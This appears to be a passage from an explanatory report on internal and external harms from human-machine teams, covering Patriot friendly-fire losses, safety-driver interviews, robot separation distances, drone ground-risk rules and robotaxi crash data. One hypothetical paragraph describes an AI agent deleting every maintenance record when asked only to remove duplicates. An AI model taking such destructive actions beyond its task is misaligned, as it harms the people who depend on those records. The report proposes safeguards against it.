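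The US Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Secretary of Defense, examined this shootdown and two other incidents. In one, a Patriot battery misidentified an American fighter as a ballistic missile and shot it down, which brought the number of aircrew killed to three. In the other, a US fighter attacked a Patriot battery. According to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*, a Patriot system mistakenly tracked the fighter, which bombed a radar in response. The Defense Science Board attributes the attack to a belief that the battery was an enemy missile system.

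Whether the deaths were internal or external depends on which boundary one uses:

| Boundary | British Tornado crew | American fighter pilot | Civilian under the debris |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Patriot battery | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| US forces | Outside | Inside | Outside |
| The coalition | Inside | Inside | Outside |

The civilian in the table is hypothetical, since the inquiries concerned military losses. "Friendly fire" describes those losses from the coalition's point of view, but all three aircrew were outside the battery's own team. UNIDIR separates these levels by listing fratricide and civilian casualties as different possible results of an autonomous weapon failure.

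The larger boundary makes a pattern visible that a single crew could easily miss. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 missions, while the Patriots engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board estimates that the batteries, about 60 in all, had millions of possible encounters with friendly aircraft. The expected number of mistaken shootdowns is

expected shootdowns = number of encounters × probability of a fatal error in each

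If there were three million encounters and one fatal error in every 1.5 million (both figures are invented), we would expect two fatal errors. A crew could go through the whole war without making one and conclude that its system was safe, even though the coalition as a whole should have expected to lose aircraft.

The losses can look negligible, however, when only the operation as a whole is considered. Two shootdowns in 41,000 missions is about one in 20,000, and the Defense Science Board judged the Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. But the Tornado's crew were exposed to a battery whose main job was to protect troops on the ground, and they had no way of knowing that it couldn't identify them.

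The boundary also affects which remedies people consider. The Patriot crew could have held their fire, but they couldn't change the Tornado's route or repair its identification system. People higher in the coalition could do both. The Ministry of Defence therefore reports recommendations for closer coordination between the organisations that plan and run operations in the airspace, and for a cockpit warning whenever the identification system fails. The Defense Science Board called for safe return corridors and more human control over the batteries. Under Leveson and Thomas's rule, an airspace planner should draw the boundary around both the battery and the aircraft, while a battery commander would draw a smaller one.

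The campus also has nested boundaries. A librarian who works for the university is outside the delivery team but inside the organisation that runs it. If a robot knocks her down, the university has to treat it as an injury to an employee, but for the delivery team it is an external harm. Recording it only as a "staff" injury groups her with the loader, even though she was never taught which way the robots travel.

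## Which risks stay inside the team?

An internal risk can start with a person, such as a tired supervisor, with the machine, such as a robot with a dirty sensor, or with the way they work together, such as when a loader trusts the robot to stop. The source matters because most safeguards address only one of these sources. For example, a rest break won't fix a problem caused by a dirty sensor.

Safety drivers test automated cars on public roads. They sit in the car, watch how it drives and take control before it gets into trouble. They are inside the team by place, role, control and employment, and a crash can injure them. For *Work with AI and Work for AI* (2023), Chu, Zong and colleagues interviewed 26 safety drivers in China in 2022. The drivers came from eight companies and had driven professionally for an average of 6.8 years. The interviews show how they understand the dangers of the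 job, but not how often safety drivers get hurt.

### Fatigue and lost skill

Of the 26 drivers, 24 said that watching a car drive itself took much more attention than driving. They had to follow the traffic, predict what the car would do and decide whether to let it. One described the work as "very brain-intensive" and felt very tired by the end of the day. Fatigue is dangerous because a tired person notices a problem later and has less time to deal with it.

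However, few of the drivers said that their attention slipped, and some felt that it sharpened the longer they drove. Many laboratory studies have found the opposite. Chu and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference. The drivers had trained for the job, city traffic kept them busy, and a mistake could have injured them. They also took regular breaks and usually drove for no more than an hour at a time. Chu and colleagues add that some drivers may not have wanted to admit lapses.

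The one-hour limit is a sensible safeguard, but the interviews can't show that it works, because there was no comparison group of drivers working longer stints. It might also suit some jobs better than others. The supervisor of the campus robots may watch a quiet screen for most of a shift, which is closer to the dull work where attention tends to drift.

Mavridou and colleagues give an example of another safeguard, a system that detects when an operator is tired and adjusts the work. On the campus, such a system might pass some of the supervisor's robots to a colleague. Their list of requirements shows that engineers ask for such functions, but it doesn't show whether the functions prevent accidents.

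Skill loss develops more slowly than fatigue. When the machine takes over a task, the person practises it less and becomes less able to judge the machine's work or step in. She then has more reason to leave the task to the machine. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* calls this capability erosion and links it to the "out-of-the-loop" problem, in which people who only supervise lose track of the situation and can't tell when something is wrong.

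Losing a skill and losing track of the situation need different remedies. A supervisor who hasn't steered a robot for six months may have lost the skill, and regular practice should help her. One who has just looked away to answer the phone still has the skill but doesn't know where the robot is, so she needs a screen that quickly brings her up to date.

The evidence on long-term loss of skill is thin. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* points out that most research relies on short laboratory studies, while deskilling may only appear after months or years of use.

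People can also lose expertise when the machine changes, as the safety drivers described. One said it took about a year to get to know the car well. But whenever engineers changed the software or hardware, drivers had to work out again what the car could handle. The engineers usually gave them only a rough idea of what was new, so the drivers tested their guesses in traffic.

New drivers trained for weeks or months, starting on simple test tracks and moving on to busy streets. The exams could be strict, and one driver said about half of his group failed. After this training, though, companies usually paid less attention to whether drivers still understood the car correctly.

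The drivers also thought that the theory lessons helped little in an emergency. One had learned from his company that the radar often misses low objects, but found it hard to act on this when an obstacle suddenly appeared. He remembered it after a fright on the road. This suggests that companies should let drivers practise responding to surprises on a closed track, and again after every major update. However, the suggestion rests on the drivers' own view of how they learn, and nobody compared their performance after different kinds of training.

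### Faulty sensing and control

A robot that works near people has to detect them, choose a safe movement and carry it out. It can fail at any of these steps.

People can become harder to detect as they approach a robot. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (Escaida Navarro, Mühlbacher-Karrer and colleagues, 2021) explains that they increasingly block the view of the camera monitoring the workspace. Touch-sensitive skin on the robot doesn't solve this, because it reacts only on contact, and the robot would have to move very slowly for the contact to be harmless.

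Proximity sensors can detect objects that a camera can't see, at distances of up to about 50 cm. One type creates a weak electric field and measures how nearby objects disturb it. It detects people reliably because the human body is large and conducts electricity, but it may miss small objects or ones that don't conduct. The same insensitivity means that a little dirt or condensation on the sensor won't affect it much. The safeguard is to combine sensors with different blind spots. A camera can follow a worker across the room, and a proximity sensor can detect her hand when her body hides it from the camera.

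Control faults often come from changes meant as improvements. An engineer told one safety driver that he had repaired the car remotely, but when the driver tested it, it almost hit an obstacle. Another driver got a new software version with strange problems that the engineers couldn't explain. The developers didn't have to ride along on road tests. Chu and colleagues argue that mistakes from every earlier stage of development therefore accumulate and become the driver's risk, and that relying on the driver alone to catch them is difficult and immoral.

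Some checks can take place before anyone is near the machine. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) compares the 2011 and 2025 editions of ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots. The 2025 edition requires companies to verify a robot's safety settings and generate a checksum, a number calculated from the settings that changes if anyone alters them. The checksum would reveal that someone had raised a robot's speed limit overnight, but not that the engineer had chosen too high a limit in the first place.

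A machine can harm its own team without moving. Suppose the university asks an AI agent to remove duplicates from the robots' maintenance records, and the agent deletes every record. Nobody is injured, but the loss is an internal harm if the records count as the team's property. The university could reduce this risk by letting the agent only mark records for a person to delete, and by keeping a backup that the agent can't reach. With several agents, the fault is harder to find because one agent's mistaken output becomes another's input.

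### How far away should a person be from a moving robot?

Among the internal risks, engineers have the most exact rules for physical contact. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* lists four ways for people and robots to share a workspace under ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification. The robot can stand still while a person is in the shared space, or the person can guide it by hand. The robot can also keep a safe distance (speed and separation monitoring) or limit how hard it hits.

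For a robot that keeps its distance, the specification sets a protective separation distance. This is the smallest gap between a person and any dangerous moving part that still lets the robot stop in time. In the form that Escaida Navarro and colleagues give, it is

S = v_h × (T_r + T_s) + v_r × T_r + B + C + Z

The first term is how far the person travels, with v_h as her speed, T_r as the time the robot takes to react and T_s as the time it takes to stop. The second is how far the robot travels at speed v_r before it starts braking. B is its braking distance. C allows for how far a hand or arm can reach into the danger area before the sensor detects it, and Z covers errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot. (The specification has separate terms for these two errors.)

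Suppose a worker walks towards a robot arm at 1.6 m/s, the speed that the specification assumes when nobody measures it. The arm is moving towards her at 1.0 m/s. It takes 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.3 seconds to stop, during which it travels 0.15 m, and the margins C and Z add up to 0.3 m:

1.6 × 0.4 + 1.0 × 0.1 + 0.15 + 0.3 = 1.19 m

The worker's walking accounts for 0.64 m, more than half of the total. The robot's stopping time matters a lot because she keeps walking while it brakes. If the arm could stop in 0.15 seconds with equally steady braking, the total would fall to about 0.88 m.

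The result also depends on what the worker is doing. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) cites a related standard, ISO 13855, which assumes 1.6 m/s for a walking person but 2.0 m/s for a reaching hand or arm. At 2.0 m/s, the distance in the example rises to 1.35 m. Someone running towards the robot could move faster than either of these speeds and reach it sooner.

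A formula like this can give too short a distance if its inputs are wrong. Escaida Navarro and colleagues calculate 0.236 m for a commercial robot arm, before adding the allowances for reaching and for uncertainty about where the person is. They assume that the arm moves at 5 m/s, stops in 0.1 seconds and travels 0.05 m while braking. But an arm that brakes steadily from 5 m/s over 0.1 seconds travels 0.25 m, which would raise the result to about 0.44 m.

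Safety measurements that were correct when taken can go out of date. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) warns that heat, wear, a heavier load or a dirty sensor can change how quickly a robot detects someone and stops. In its example, the robot needs a separation of 1.90 m under the stated conditions, so a person 2.0 m away would seem to have 10 cm to spare. Under the actual conditions that day, the robot needs about 2.86 m, so she is about 0.86 m too close. An engineer who measured the stopping time only once, when the robot was new, would not know that the required distance had grown.

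The current distance can also be misleading, because a worker 1.5 m from a robot may be walking towards it or away from it. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) therefore proposes that the robot predict how close the person will get while it brakes and use that distance to control its speed. The prediction assumes that the person's acceleration stays constant during the short braking period. People move less steadily than that, so the margin C has to cover the error.

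Setting a safe distance is harder still for humanoid robots. An industrial arm is bolted to the floor, but a humanoid can walk towards the person. It also has to keep its balance while it stops, so its stopping time depends on where it is in its stride. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* therefore uses the longest measured stopping time and presents the resulting distance as a worst-case estimate, not a certified one.

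In practice, a robot can slow down before it has to stop. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a laser scanner that watches two zones around a robot. The robot stops when someone enters the inner zone and runs at normal speed when both are clear. In between, its speed rises evenly with distance:

speed = normal speed × (d − d₀) ÷ (d₁ − d₀)

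Here d is the person's distance from the robot, and the inner and outer zones end at distances d₀ and d₁. If d₀ is 1.2 m and d₁ is 2.4 m, the robot moves at half speed when someone is 1.8 m away.

Workers and managers lose production time with every slowdown, which gives them a reason to bypass the scanner. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* tries to reduce this loss by recording where people actually stand and adjusting the zones to match. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 also gives guidance on preventing people from bypassing safeguards where they load machines by hand.

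ISO (2025) moved most of the requirements of ISO/TS 15066 into part 2 of ISO 10218, which covers complete robot installations. The rules on separation distance are in a normative annex, so a company must follow them to claim that it meets the standard. The formula above comes from the 2016 specification, so anyone designing an installation now should work from the annex instead.

The new edition also covers robots that are allowed to touch people. According to Hartmann and colleagues, it gives force and pressure limits for 29 regions of the body. It distinguishes between a body part that the robot clamps against something and one that can recoil after a blow. Companies have to measure these forces and pressures when they check an installation. However, the annex with the limits is informative, meaning it is guidance and not binding.

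ISO 10218 deals almost entirely with internal risk, although it doesn't use the term. ISO describes the industrial settings covered by the standard as workplaces where the public is excluded or has restricted access and the people allowed in are working adults. Hartmann and colleagues note that part 1 also does not cover service robots that interact with the public. The campus delivery robots therefore fall outside the standard, even though the loader at the kitchen door faces much the same danger as a factory worker.

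Separation monitoring has a stronger basis than most safeguards against internal risk, because engineers can calculate the required distance from speeds and times, then measure whether a robot stops within it. These tests don't measure how often workers are injured. A worker can still be hurt by a robot that passes every test, for instance if she climbs behind it to clear a jam where the scanner can't detect her.

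### Overreliance

Overreliance means trusting a machine more than its performance warrants. It usually starts when a machine does one task well and the person using it concludes that it is good at other tasks too, which psychologists call a halo effect. She then checks its work less often, and because most of it is correct, nothing bad happens until the machine makes a serious mistake and she misses it.

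A better machine can therefore make the team less safe. The chance that a mistake gets through is

chance of an uncaught mistake = chance the machine errs × chance the person misses the error

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an automated car makes a dangerous mistake at one junction in 1,000, and its driver misses 1% of these mistakes. An uncaught mistake then happens at one junction in 100,000. Engineers improve the car so that it makes a dangerous mistake at only one junction in 10,000, but the driver relaxes and now misses 20% of them. Uncaught mistakes now happen at one junction in 50,000, so the driver's risk has doubled even though the car makes mistakes a tenth as often.

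However, 21 of the 26 safety drivers preferred to take control in a risky situation, even when the car's decision might be right. One said he would keep overruling the car even after it had been right many times and he had been wrong. Chu and colleagues contrast this with two earlier studies, in which people facing urgent decisions in highly automated vehicles tended to accept the system's suggestions.

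The drivers' job may explain some of this. Their companies hired them to find the car's faults, they had seen it fail, and several could lose their jobs over an accident. An ordinary owner has none of these reasons to stay suspicious. Overreliance may therefore still be a problem in automated cars despite the interviews, though laboratory studies don't prove that professionals will inevitably become overreliant.

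Too little trust is also dangerous. A driver who takes the wheel while the car is avoiding an obstacle may steer into the obstacle. The aim is for people to trust the machine as much as is warranted in each situation, which requires knowing its weaknesses.

*Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* reports that explanations can backfire by making people rely more on the machine. A detailed explanation takes effort to read, so a busy person may skip it and accept the recommendation.

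Designers can also make people think before they accept an answer, for example by asking for their own judgement first. Buçinca and colleagues, whose 2021 work the synthesis cites, found that such "cognitive forcing functions" can reduce overreliance, but they add work and frustration. A doctor might accept this for a difficult diagnosis, but a safety driver has no time for an extra step before braking. In a car, the better safeguard is probably to teach drivers the specific situations in which the automation fails.

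### Mode confusion and late handover

Many machines behave differently depending on their mode, and a person who is wrong about the mode may do something dangerous. The cars in Chu and colleagues' study had one of two levels of automation. When a car at the lower level met a situation it couldn't handle, it handed control to the driver. A car at the higher level went into a safe state instead, for example by pulling over, and waited for the driver to take control. Nine of the 26 drivers had worked with both levels. A driver who moved from the lower to the higher level could easily wait for a handover that the car would not start.

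Confusion can also arise when two people share a machine and each knows only part of the situation. Suppose a campus robot halts at the kitchen door because it can't find a way forward. The loader doesn't know it is waiting for a command, so she assumes it is switched off and reaches under it to free a trapped napkin. The supervisor sees a clear path on the screen and tells the robot to continue, not knowing that her hand is there.

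A notice whenever the mode changes would help. Mavridou and colleagues started from this kind of requirement, found in a NASA standard, when developing their categories. A light on the robot could show the loader that the robot is paused and may move. But people stop paying attention to warnings when there are too many, so constant flashing may not make the robot any safer.

A physical or software lock is more reliable than a notice because it doesn't depend on anyone paying attention. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 includes interlocks that prevent a machine from restarting by itself, and it gives local control priority over remote control. On the campus robot, these features would let the loader press a button that blocks the supervisor's command until she presses it again, though she would still have to remember to press it.

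Taking over in time is a separate problem. Before a driver can prevent a crash, she has to notice the danger, realise that the car isn't dealing with it and act, and the car then has to respond. The time she has for this is

time left = (distance to the obstacle − braking distance) ÷ speed

A car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 14 m every second, and with hard braking it needs about 14 m to stop. If an obstacle is 42 m away, the driver has

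(42 − 14) ÷ 14 = 2 seconds

If she waits one second to find out whether the car will brake by itself, she has used up half of that time.

Some companies asked their drivers not to take over too early in a difficult situation, because they wanted to record how the car would react. Others told drivers to take over as soon as something felt wrong. Most drivers followed their company's policy when the danger was low, but said they ignored it in an emergency. One admitted to occasionally letting the car behave strangely on an empty road because he was curious what it would do.

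Company policy is therefore part of the handover problem. Rewarding drivers for letting the car continue leaves them less time to take over, and better reflexes or a louder alarm can only partly make up for this. The simplest safeguard is to tell drivers to take over early and accept the loss of some data. One of the drivers also pointed out that some dangers leave no time to take over.

Chu and colleagues cite Villemeur's (1992) claim that a person supervising a machine is almost certain to make the wrong decision when something unexpected and serious happens within a short time. This can't be true of every emergency, since safety drivers routinely take over from their cars. But it is a reasonable assumption for a designer, because it implies that the machine should be able to reach a safe state without human help.

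That approach also puts the person inside the car at risk. The drivers reported that very cautious cars brake so readily to avoid a collision that other vehicles run into them from behind. Drivers then have to watch the road behind the car as well as in front, and novices sometimes fail to do both.

### How one risk leads to another

These risks seldom occur alone. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* describes six clusters of problems, drawn from earlier literature on fields such as health care, journalism, education and defence, and proposes how they contribute to one another. The last column applies these clusters to the delivery robots with hypothetical examples.

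| Cluster | What goes wrong | How it could hurt the delivery team |
|---|---|---|
| Trust miscalibration | People rely on the machine too much or too little | The loader assumes that a robot will always stop for her foot |
| Cognitive burden | Checking the machine overloads people | The supervisor misses one warning among dozens |
| Accountability gap | It is unclear who is responsible | The loader and the supervisor each expect the other to report a faulty robot |
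| Capability erosion | People lose skills they no longer practise | The supervisor steers a robot for the first time in months and hits the loader |
| Goal misalignment | The machine pursues something other than what people value | A robot saves time by leaving before the loader has stepped back |
| AI anxiety and technostress | People struggle to keep up with the machine or fear that it will replace them | An exhausted loader stops checking that the lid is closed |

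One proposed chain of risks starts with cognitive burden. A supervisor who has to check too many warnings begins to over-rely on the system, accepting whatever it recommends. She then gets less practice at judging for herself, and her skill declines. As she loses confidence, she becomes anxious about the work and leaves even more of it to the machine.

The chain is plausible, but the synthesis does not test it. It describes the strength and direction of the links between clusters as largely untested and notes that most of the literature comes from well-resourced Western institutions. Even if two problems often occur together, one may not cause the other. For example, a badly run workplace could produce both exhausted supervisors and poor training.

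The interviews with safety drivers are a small check from outside that literature, and they support some of the clusters better than others. The drivers said the work required heavy attention, and several feared losing their jobs to better cars. One wanted the technology to improve because it would make his work easier, but not so much that it replaced him. But the drivers were reluctant to trust the car in an emergency, which doesn't fit a chain in which overloaded people defer to the machine.

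The accountability gap was especially clear. When the driver and the car shared control just before a crash, it could be hard to establish which of them had caused it. Drivers might be blamed for the collision if they took over, or for failing to do their job if they didn't. Chinese traffic law held the driver responsible even for violations the automated system caused. Companies might compensate drivers financially but couldn't restore their lost licence points. Two-thirds of the drivers considered their company's rules on responsibility unfair.

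Such rules can affect safety as well as fairness. Some companies reduced a driver's responsibility for an accident if the car was driving itself when it happened, which gives the driver a reason to keep her hands off the wheel. The drivers who discussed this said they would take over anyway, because they couldn't sit and watch a crash happen. But people may not act in a car as they say they would in an interview, and a company's safety shouldn't depend on its drivers acting against their own interests.

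A safeguard against one risk can make another worse. More warnings may help a supervisor notice a stuck robot but add to her workload, and asking her to confirm every decision may keep her skills fresh but wear her out. Whoever introduces a safeguard should therefore measure its effects on other risks as well as on the one it is meant to reduce. If the university adds an alarm to the supervisor's screen, it should record how quickly she responds to the existing alarms as well as the new one.

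## Which risks reach people outside the team?

People outside the team who encounter a machine lack the training that team members get. A passer-by on the campus also has no warning that a robot is coming round the hedge and no button to stop it.

*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes how engineers grade hazards under ISO 26262, a safety standard for road vehicles. They consider a hazard's severity, people's exposure to it and its controllability, which roughly means how well someone can still prevent the harm. In an ordinary car, that someone is mostly the driver. The paper identifies a potential problem in applying controllability to a vehicle with nobody on board, where the only person left to react may be a pedestrian jumping aside.

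Human-machine teams can physically harm bystanders, disrupt the work of other organisations, or harm society at large. The engineers and regulators who study these harms rarely call them external, so assigning a case to one of these three levels takes some interpretation.

### Bodily harm to bystanders

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study of robotaxi crashes, mentions a nine-year-old whom a Waymo robotaxi struck in a school zone. The child had minor injuries, and the US National Transportation Safety Board opened an investigation. The injury was an external harm because the child had no part in the taxi's work.

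Designers can give bystanders some of the warning they lack, such as a sound when a robot is about to start or a light when it is braking. But bystanders have to notice and understand the signal within a second or two, which is hard for a nine-year-old. A light meant to show pedestrians that a car has detected them could even be dangerous, because someone may see it and step into the road when the car has detected somebody else. A braking light at the front is safer because it only shows what the car is doing.

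An exclusion zone, such as a fence around a factory robot, protects bystanders even when they aren't paying attention, but a university can't close a public path for robots delivering lunch. Drones pose the same problem, and aviation authorities have worked out in some detail how much risk a drone may impose on the people below.

### The risk to people under a drone

A simple estimate of this risk multiplies four numbers:

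deaths per flight hour = crashes per flight hour × area struck × people per m² × chance that a person struck dies

Suppose a drone crashes once in 10,000 flight hours and strikes 10 m² of ground. It flies over a suburb with 1,000 people per square kilometre, or 0.001 per square metre, and half of the people it strikes die. (All these figures are illustrative.)

0.0001 × 10 × 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0000005

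That is 5 deaths in 10 million flight hours. The area times the density is 0.01, so about one crash in a hundred hits someone. Over a city centre with 20,000 people per square kilometre, the same drone would be twenty times as dangerous.

The operator can lower every number in the formula by maintaining the motors, choosing a smaller drone, flying over fields and fitting a parachute. A man gardening under the flight path can lower his risk only by going indoors, and he has no reason to do that if he doesn't know the drone is there.

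The formula assumes that a crash is equally likely anywhere along the route. If drones crash mostly while landing, and people gather to watch them land, using the suburb's average population density underestimates the risk. A rate per flight hour also doesn't limit the total number of deaths. If a company's fleet flew 2 million hours a year at the rate in the example, we would expect it to kill one person a year.

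### How the European method grades ground risk

European drone operators can use a table instead of doing this multiplication themselves. The table is part of the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a method for flights that are too risky for the lightest set of rules but don't need the full certification of an airliner. The current version, SORA 2.5, is in *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025), which the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) adopted in September 2025. EASA's *ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025) names JARUS, a group of aviation authorities, as the developer of SORA 2.5. Finland's authority, Traficom, has accepted only this version for new applications since 31 March 2026, according to its *EASA has published the SORA 2.5 risk assessment methodology*.

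The target for ground risk is fewer than one death per million flight hours among people who aren't involved in the flight. EASA chose this target so that drones would endanger outsiders no more than crewed aircraft do. The example drone's rate of 5 deaths per 10 million flight hours is half the limit.

That result depends on the definition of the area struck. In a 2023 draft guideline, EASA defined a drone's "critical area" as the area of ground where a crash would be expected to hit and kill a standing person. This definition already accounts for the chance of death, so the factor of 0.5 is not needed. If the 10 m² in the example were a critical area, the drone would cause one death per million hours and would not meet the target.

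In the table, operators look up an intrinsic ground risk class from 1 to 10. Part of it looks like this:

| People per km² | Typical area | Drone up to 1 m and 25 m/s | Up to 3 m and 35 m/s | Up to 8 m and 75 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled ground area | Closed to uninvolved people | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Under 5 | Forest, desert | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Under 50 | Small farms | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Under 500 | Homes on large plots | 4 | 5 | 6 |
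| Under 5,000 | Suburb | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Under 50,000 | City centre | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Over 50,000 | Crowd | 7 | 8 | Not covered |

Each row has about ten times as many people as the row above it and adds one point, so each point represents roughly a tenfold change in risk. A small drone over the suburb in the example is in class 5.

The operator has to use the highest population density anywhere under the flight area or in the buffer around it, where an out-of-control drone should come down. The operator therefore can't average the density of a crowded playground with that of the empty fields beside it.

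Operators can subtract points for safeguards. They can subtract one or two if buildings shelter most of the people below, one or two for restrictions such as flying when fewer people are about, and one if someone watches the ground during the flight. They can also subtract one or two for making the impact less deadly, for example with a parachute. With one point for shelter and one for a parachute, the suburban drone drops from class 5 to class 3. Subtracting a point is a strong claim, because each point stands for a 90% reduction. A parachute that fails to open one time in five falls short of that, since it can't reduce deaths by more than 80%.

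SORA therefore ties the points a safeguard earns to the evidence that it works. At the lowest level of assurance, the operator only declares that the safeguard works. At the middle level, the operator has supporting evidence, and at the highest level, the authority or a body it designates checks the claim. Weak evidence limits the credit even for a good safeguard, so an excellent parachute backed only by a declaration earns no points.

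The final ground class and a separate class for collisions with aircraft determine which of six assurance levels applies. The higher the level, the less often the operator may lose control of the drone and the more evidence the authority requires. If the ground class is still above 7 after all deductions, the flight is outside SORA and needs certification.

The top row of the table covers an exclusion zone. If the operator clears the suburb's streets of everyone who isn't involved, the small drone moves from class 5 to class 1 without any change to the machine. The operator is then fully responsible for keeping people out, and the authority may ask how they do it.

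SORA's scope is almost the reverse of that of ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots. SORA covers people outside the team and leaves the crew to other procedures, on the grounds that the crew have agreed to take part. It counts only deaths, partly because people almost always report them, so a drone that blinds someone would not count toward its target for ground risk. SORA also leaves out damage to critical infrastructure, such as power lines, because countries differ in how much it matters to them. EASA recommends assessing that risk separately with whoever runs the infrastructure.

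Drone flights usually involve teamwork between the crew and the drone. A remote pilot is in charge, and the crew must try to bring a straying drone back before they lose control of it. But EASA notes that some highly automated designs may not allow the pilot to intervene at all. SORA's procedures still protect people on the ground in that case, but the crew and the drone would hardly be working as a team.

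### Who gets hurt in robotaxi crashes?

Robotaxis provide the best evidence on how machines affect different groups of people. A Waymo car drives itself but can request information from a remote worker in an unusual situation, so the car and the worker form a team. The passenger could be counted as inside or outside that team.

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Over that distance, the company reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury than it would expect from human drivers. The method for this comparison comes from a peer-reviewed company study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covered 56.7 million miles.

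Teoh and colleagues provide an outside check in a preprint published by the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), although their mileage data came from Waymo. They read the crash reports that robotaxi companies must file with the federal government and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same places.

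| Person hit or hurt | Waymo: injury crashes in 271.3 million miles | Teoh and colleagues: police-reportable crashes in 50 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 7, with 93 expected from human drivers | 1, with about 4 expected |
| Cyclist | 9, with 65 expected | 3, with 2 or 3 expected |
| Motorcyclist | 8, with 43 expected | 1, with 2 or 3 expected |
| Person in the robotaxi | No injury rate | No injury rate |

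The numbers in the last column are too small to show a difference for any of these groups. For cyclists, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 62% below that of human drivers to nearly four times as high. Teoh and colleagues therefore neither confirm nor contradict Waymo's claims about pedestrians and cyclists, but they support its claim of fewer crashes overall.

The two comparisons also assume very different crash rates for human drivers. Waymo expects human drivers to have about four times as many pedestrian crashes per mile as Teoh and colleagues found in police records. The company raises its figure to account for unreported injury crashes and adjusts for where in each city its cars drive. Both adjustments are reasonable, since many drivers don't report crashes and robotaxis do much of their driving on busy streets. At Teoh and colleagues' rate, however, we would expect about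 23 pedestrian crashes over Waymo's mileage, so Waymo's seven would be a reduction of about 70% instead of 93%. For cyclists, the reduction would shrink from 86% to about a third. This is a rough calculation because the cities and years differ, but the size of the benefit clearly depends on the baseline.

Neither comparison can show how many robotaxi passengers got hurt. The federal reports list only the worst injury in each crash, not how many people were injured. Waymo's nearest substitute is the rate at which airbags open in its own cars, which is 95% lower than for human drivers. But airbags also open in empty cars, so this rate measures the force of crashes rather than injuries.

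Internal and external harm are hard to separate in Waymo's injury crashes. In 88 of them, one vehicle ran into the back of another. The injured person could have been a passenger in the robotaxi or someone in the other car, who is as much an outside party as a pedestrian. These rear-end crashes were 48% less frequent than expected, a much smaller reduction than for pedestrians.

Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, analysed federal reports from all robotaxi operators and found that, in the more severe rear-end crashes, robotaxis were hit from behind about eight times as often as they hit another vehicle. For human drivers, the two happen equally often. This could mean that robotaxis rarely run into others, but if they brake more abruptly than other drivers expect, the ratio makes them look safer than they are. Jang found no sign of such a bias in how the cars were moving at impact.

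Empty cars also make robotaxis look safer. Jang compared the share of crashes in which someone got hurt:

| Vehicle | Crashes with an injury |
|---|---|
| Driverless car, empty | 14% |
| Driverless car, occupied | 44% |
| Driverless cars, all | 28% |
| Human-driven car | 66% |

Jang attributes about 42% of the gap between robotaxis and human drivers to empty cars. The analysis is a preprint by one researcher, and occupied robotaxis may take different routes at different times from empty ones. But Teoh and colleagues also found that 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in their comparison were empty. Having no passenger to injure is a real benefit, but an empty car can still hit a cyclist. The risk to people outside depends only on how often the car hits them and how hard.

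The federal reports also include many very minor incidents. Across all companies, Teoh and colleagues counted 736 crashes on public roads, of which 83 involved a pedestrian, a cyclist, a motorcyclist or someone on a scooter or similar device. Only 20 of those 83 seemed serious enough for an ordinary person to call the police.

### Why road and workplace counts don't match

It would be useful to know whether autonomous machines do more harm to insiders or to outsiders. One might try to compare injuries from robots at work with injuries from robotaxis on the road, but the two kinds of register contain different victims:

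| Injured person | Employer's injury records | Federal robotaxi reports |
|---|---|---|
| Loader hit at the kitchen door | Usually | No |
| Passer-by hit by a delivery robot | No | Probably not |
| Safety driver hurt in a test car | Usually | Yes |
| Pedestrian hit by a robotaxi | Only if at work | Yes |

Adding the two registers would count the safety driver twice and probably miss the passer-by altogether.

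The registers also measure exposure differently. Workplace injury rates usually refer to hours worked or the number of workers, while road injury rates refer to miles driven. Suppose that the faster campus robots injure four loaders and five passers-by in a year, that ten loaders spend 1,500 hours each near the robots, and that people walk past a robot 2 million times for five seconds each. (These are invented numbers.) The risks are then

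loaders: 4 injuries ÷ 15,000 hours = 0.27 per 1,000 hours

passers-by: 5 injuries ÷ 2,800 hours = 1.8 per 1,000 hours

An hour near a robot is almost seven times as dangerous for passers-by as for loaders. But a loader has a 40% chance of injury in a year, while a person who walks past once has a one in 400,000 chance. Someone could therefore use the same nine injuries to argue that either group needs more protection.

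Even crash records for driverless cars and human drivers may not be comparable. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that driverless car companies once had to report even a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot. The government raised the reporting threshold in 2025, but people still don't report around half of their crashes. Companies don't have to publish their mileage, and only Waymo does, so outsiders can't work out how often other companies' cars crash.

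A tow doesn't reliably indicate a serious crash, because companies also tow robotaxis that have little damage but can't resume driving by themselves. Jang found 791 incidents in which only the robotaxi needed towing, compared with 159 in which the other vehicle did.

Better incident reporting would address much of this. Teoh and colleagues want companies to report their mileage by month, place and type of operation, and to distinguish a remote worker who steers the car from one who only advises it. Each report should also state who was hurt and whether they were in the robotaxi, so that readers can judge external risk.

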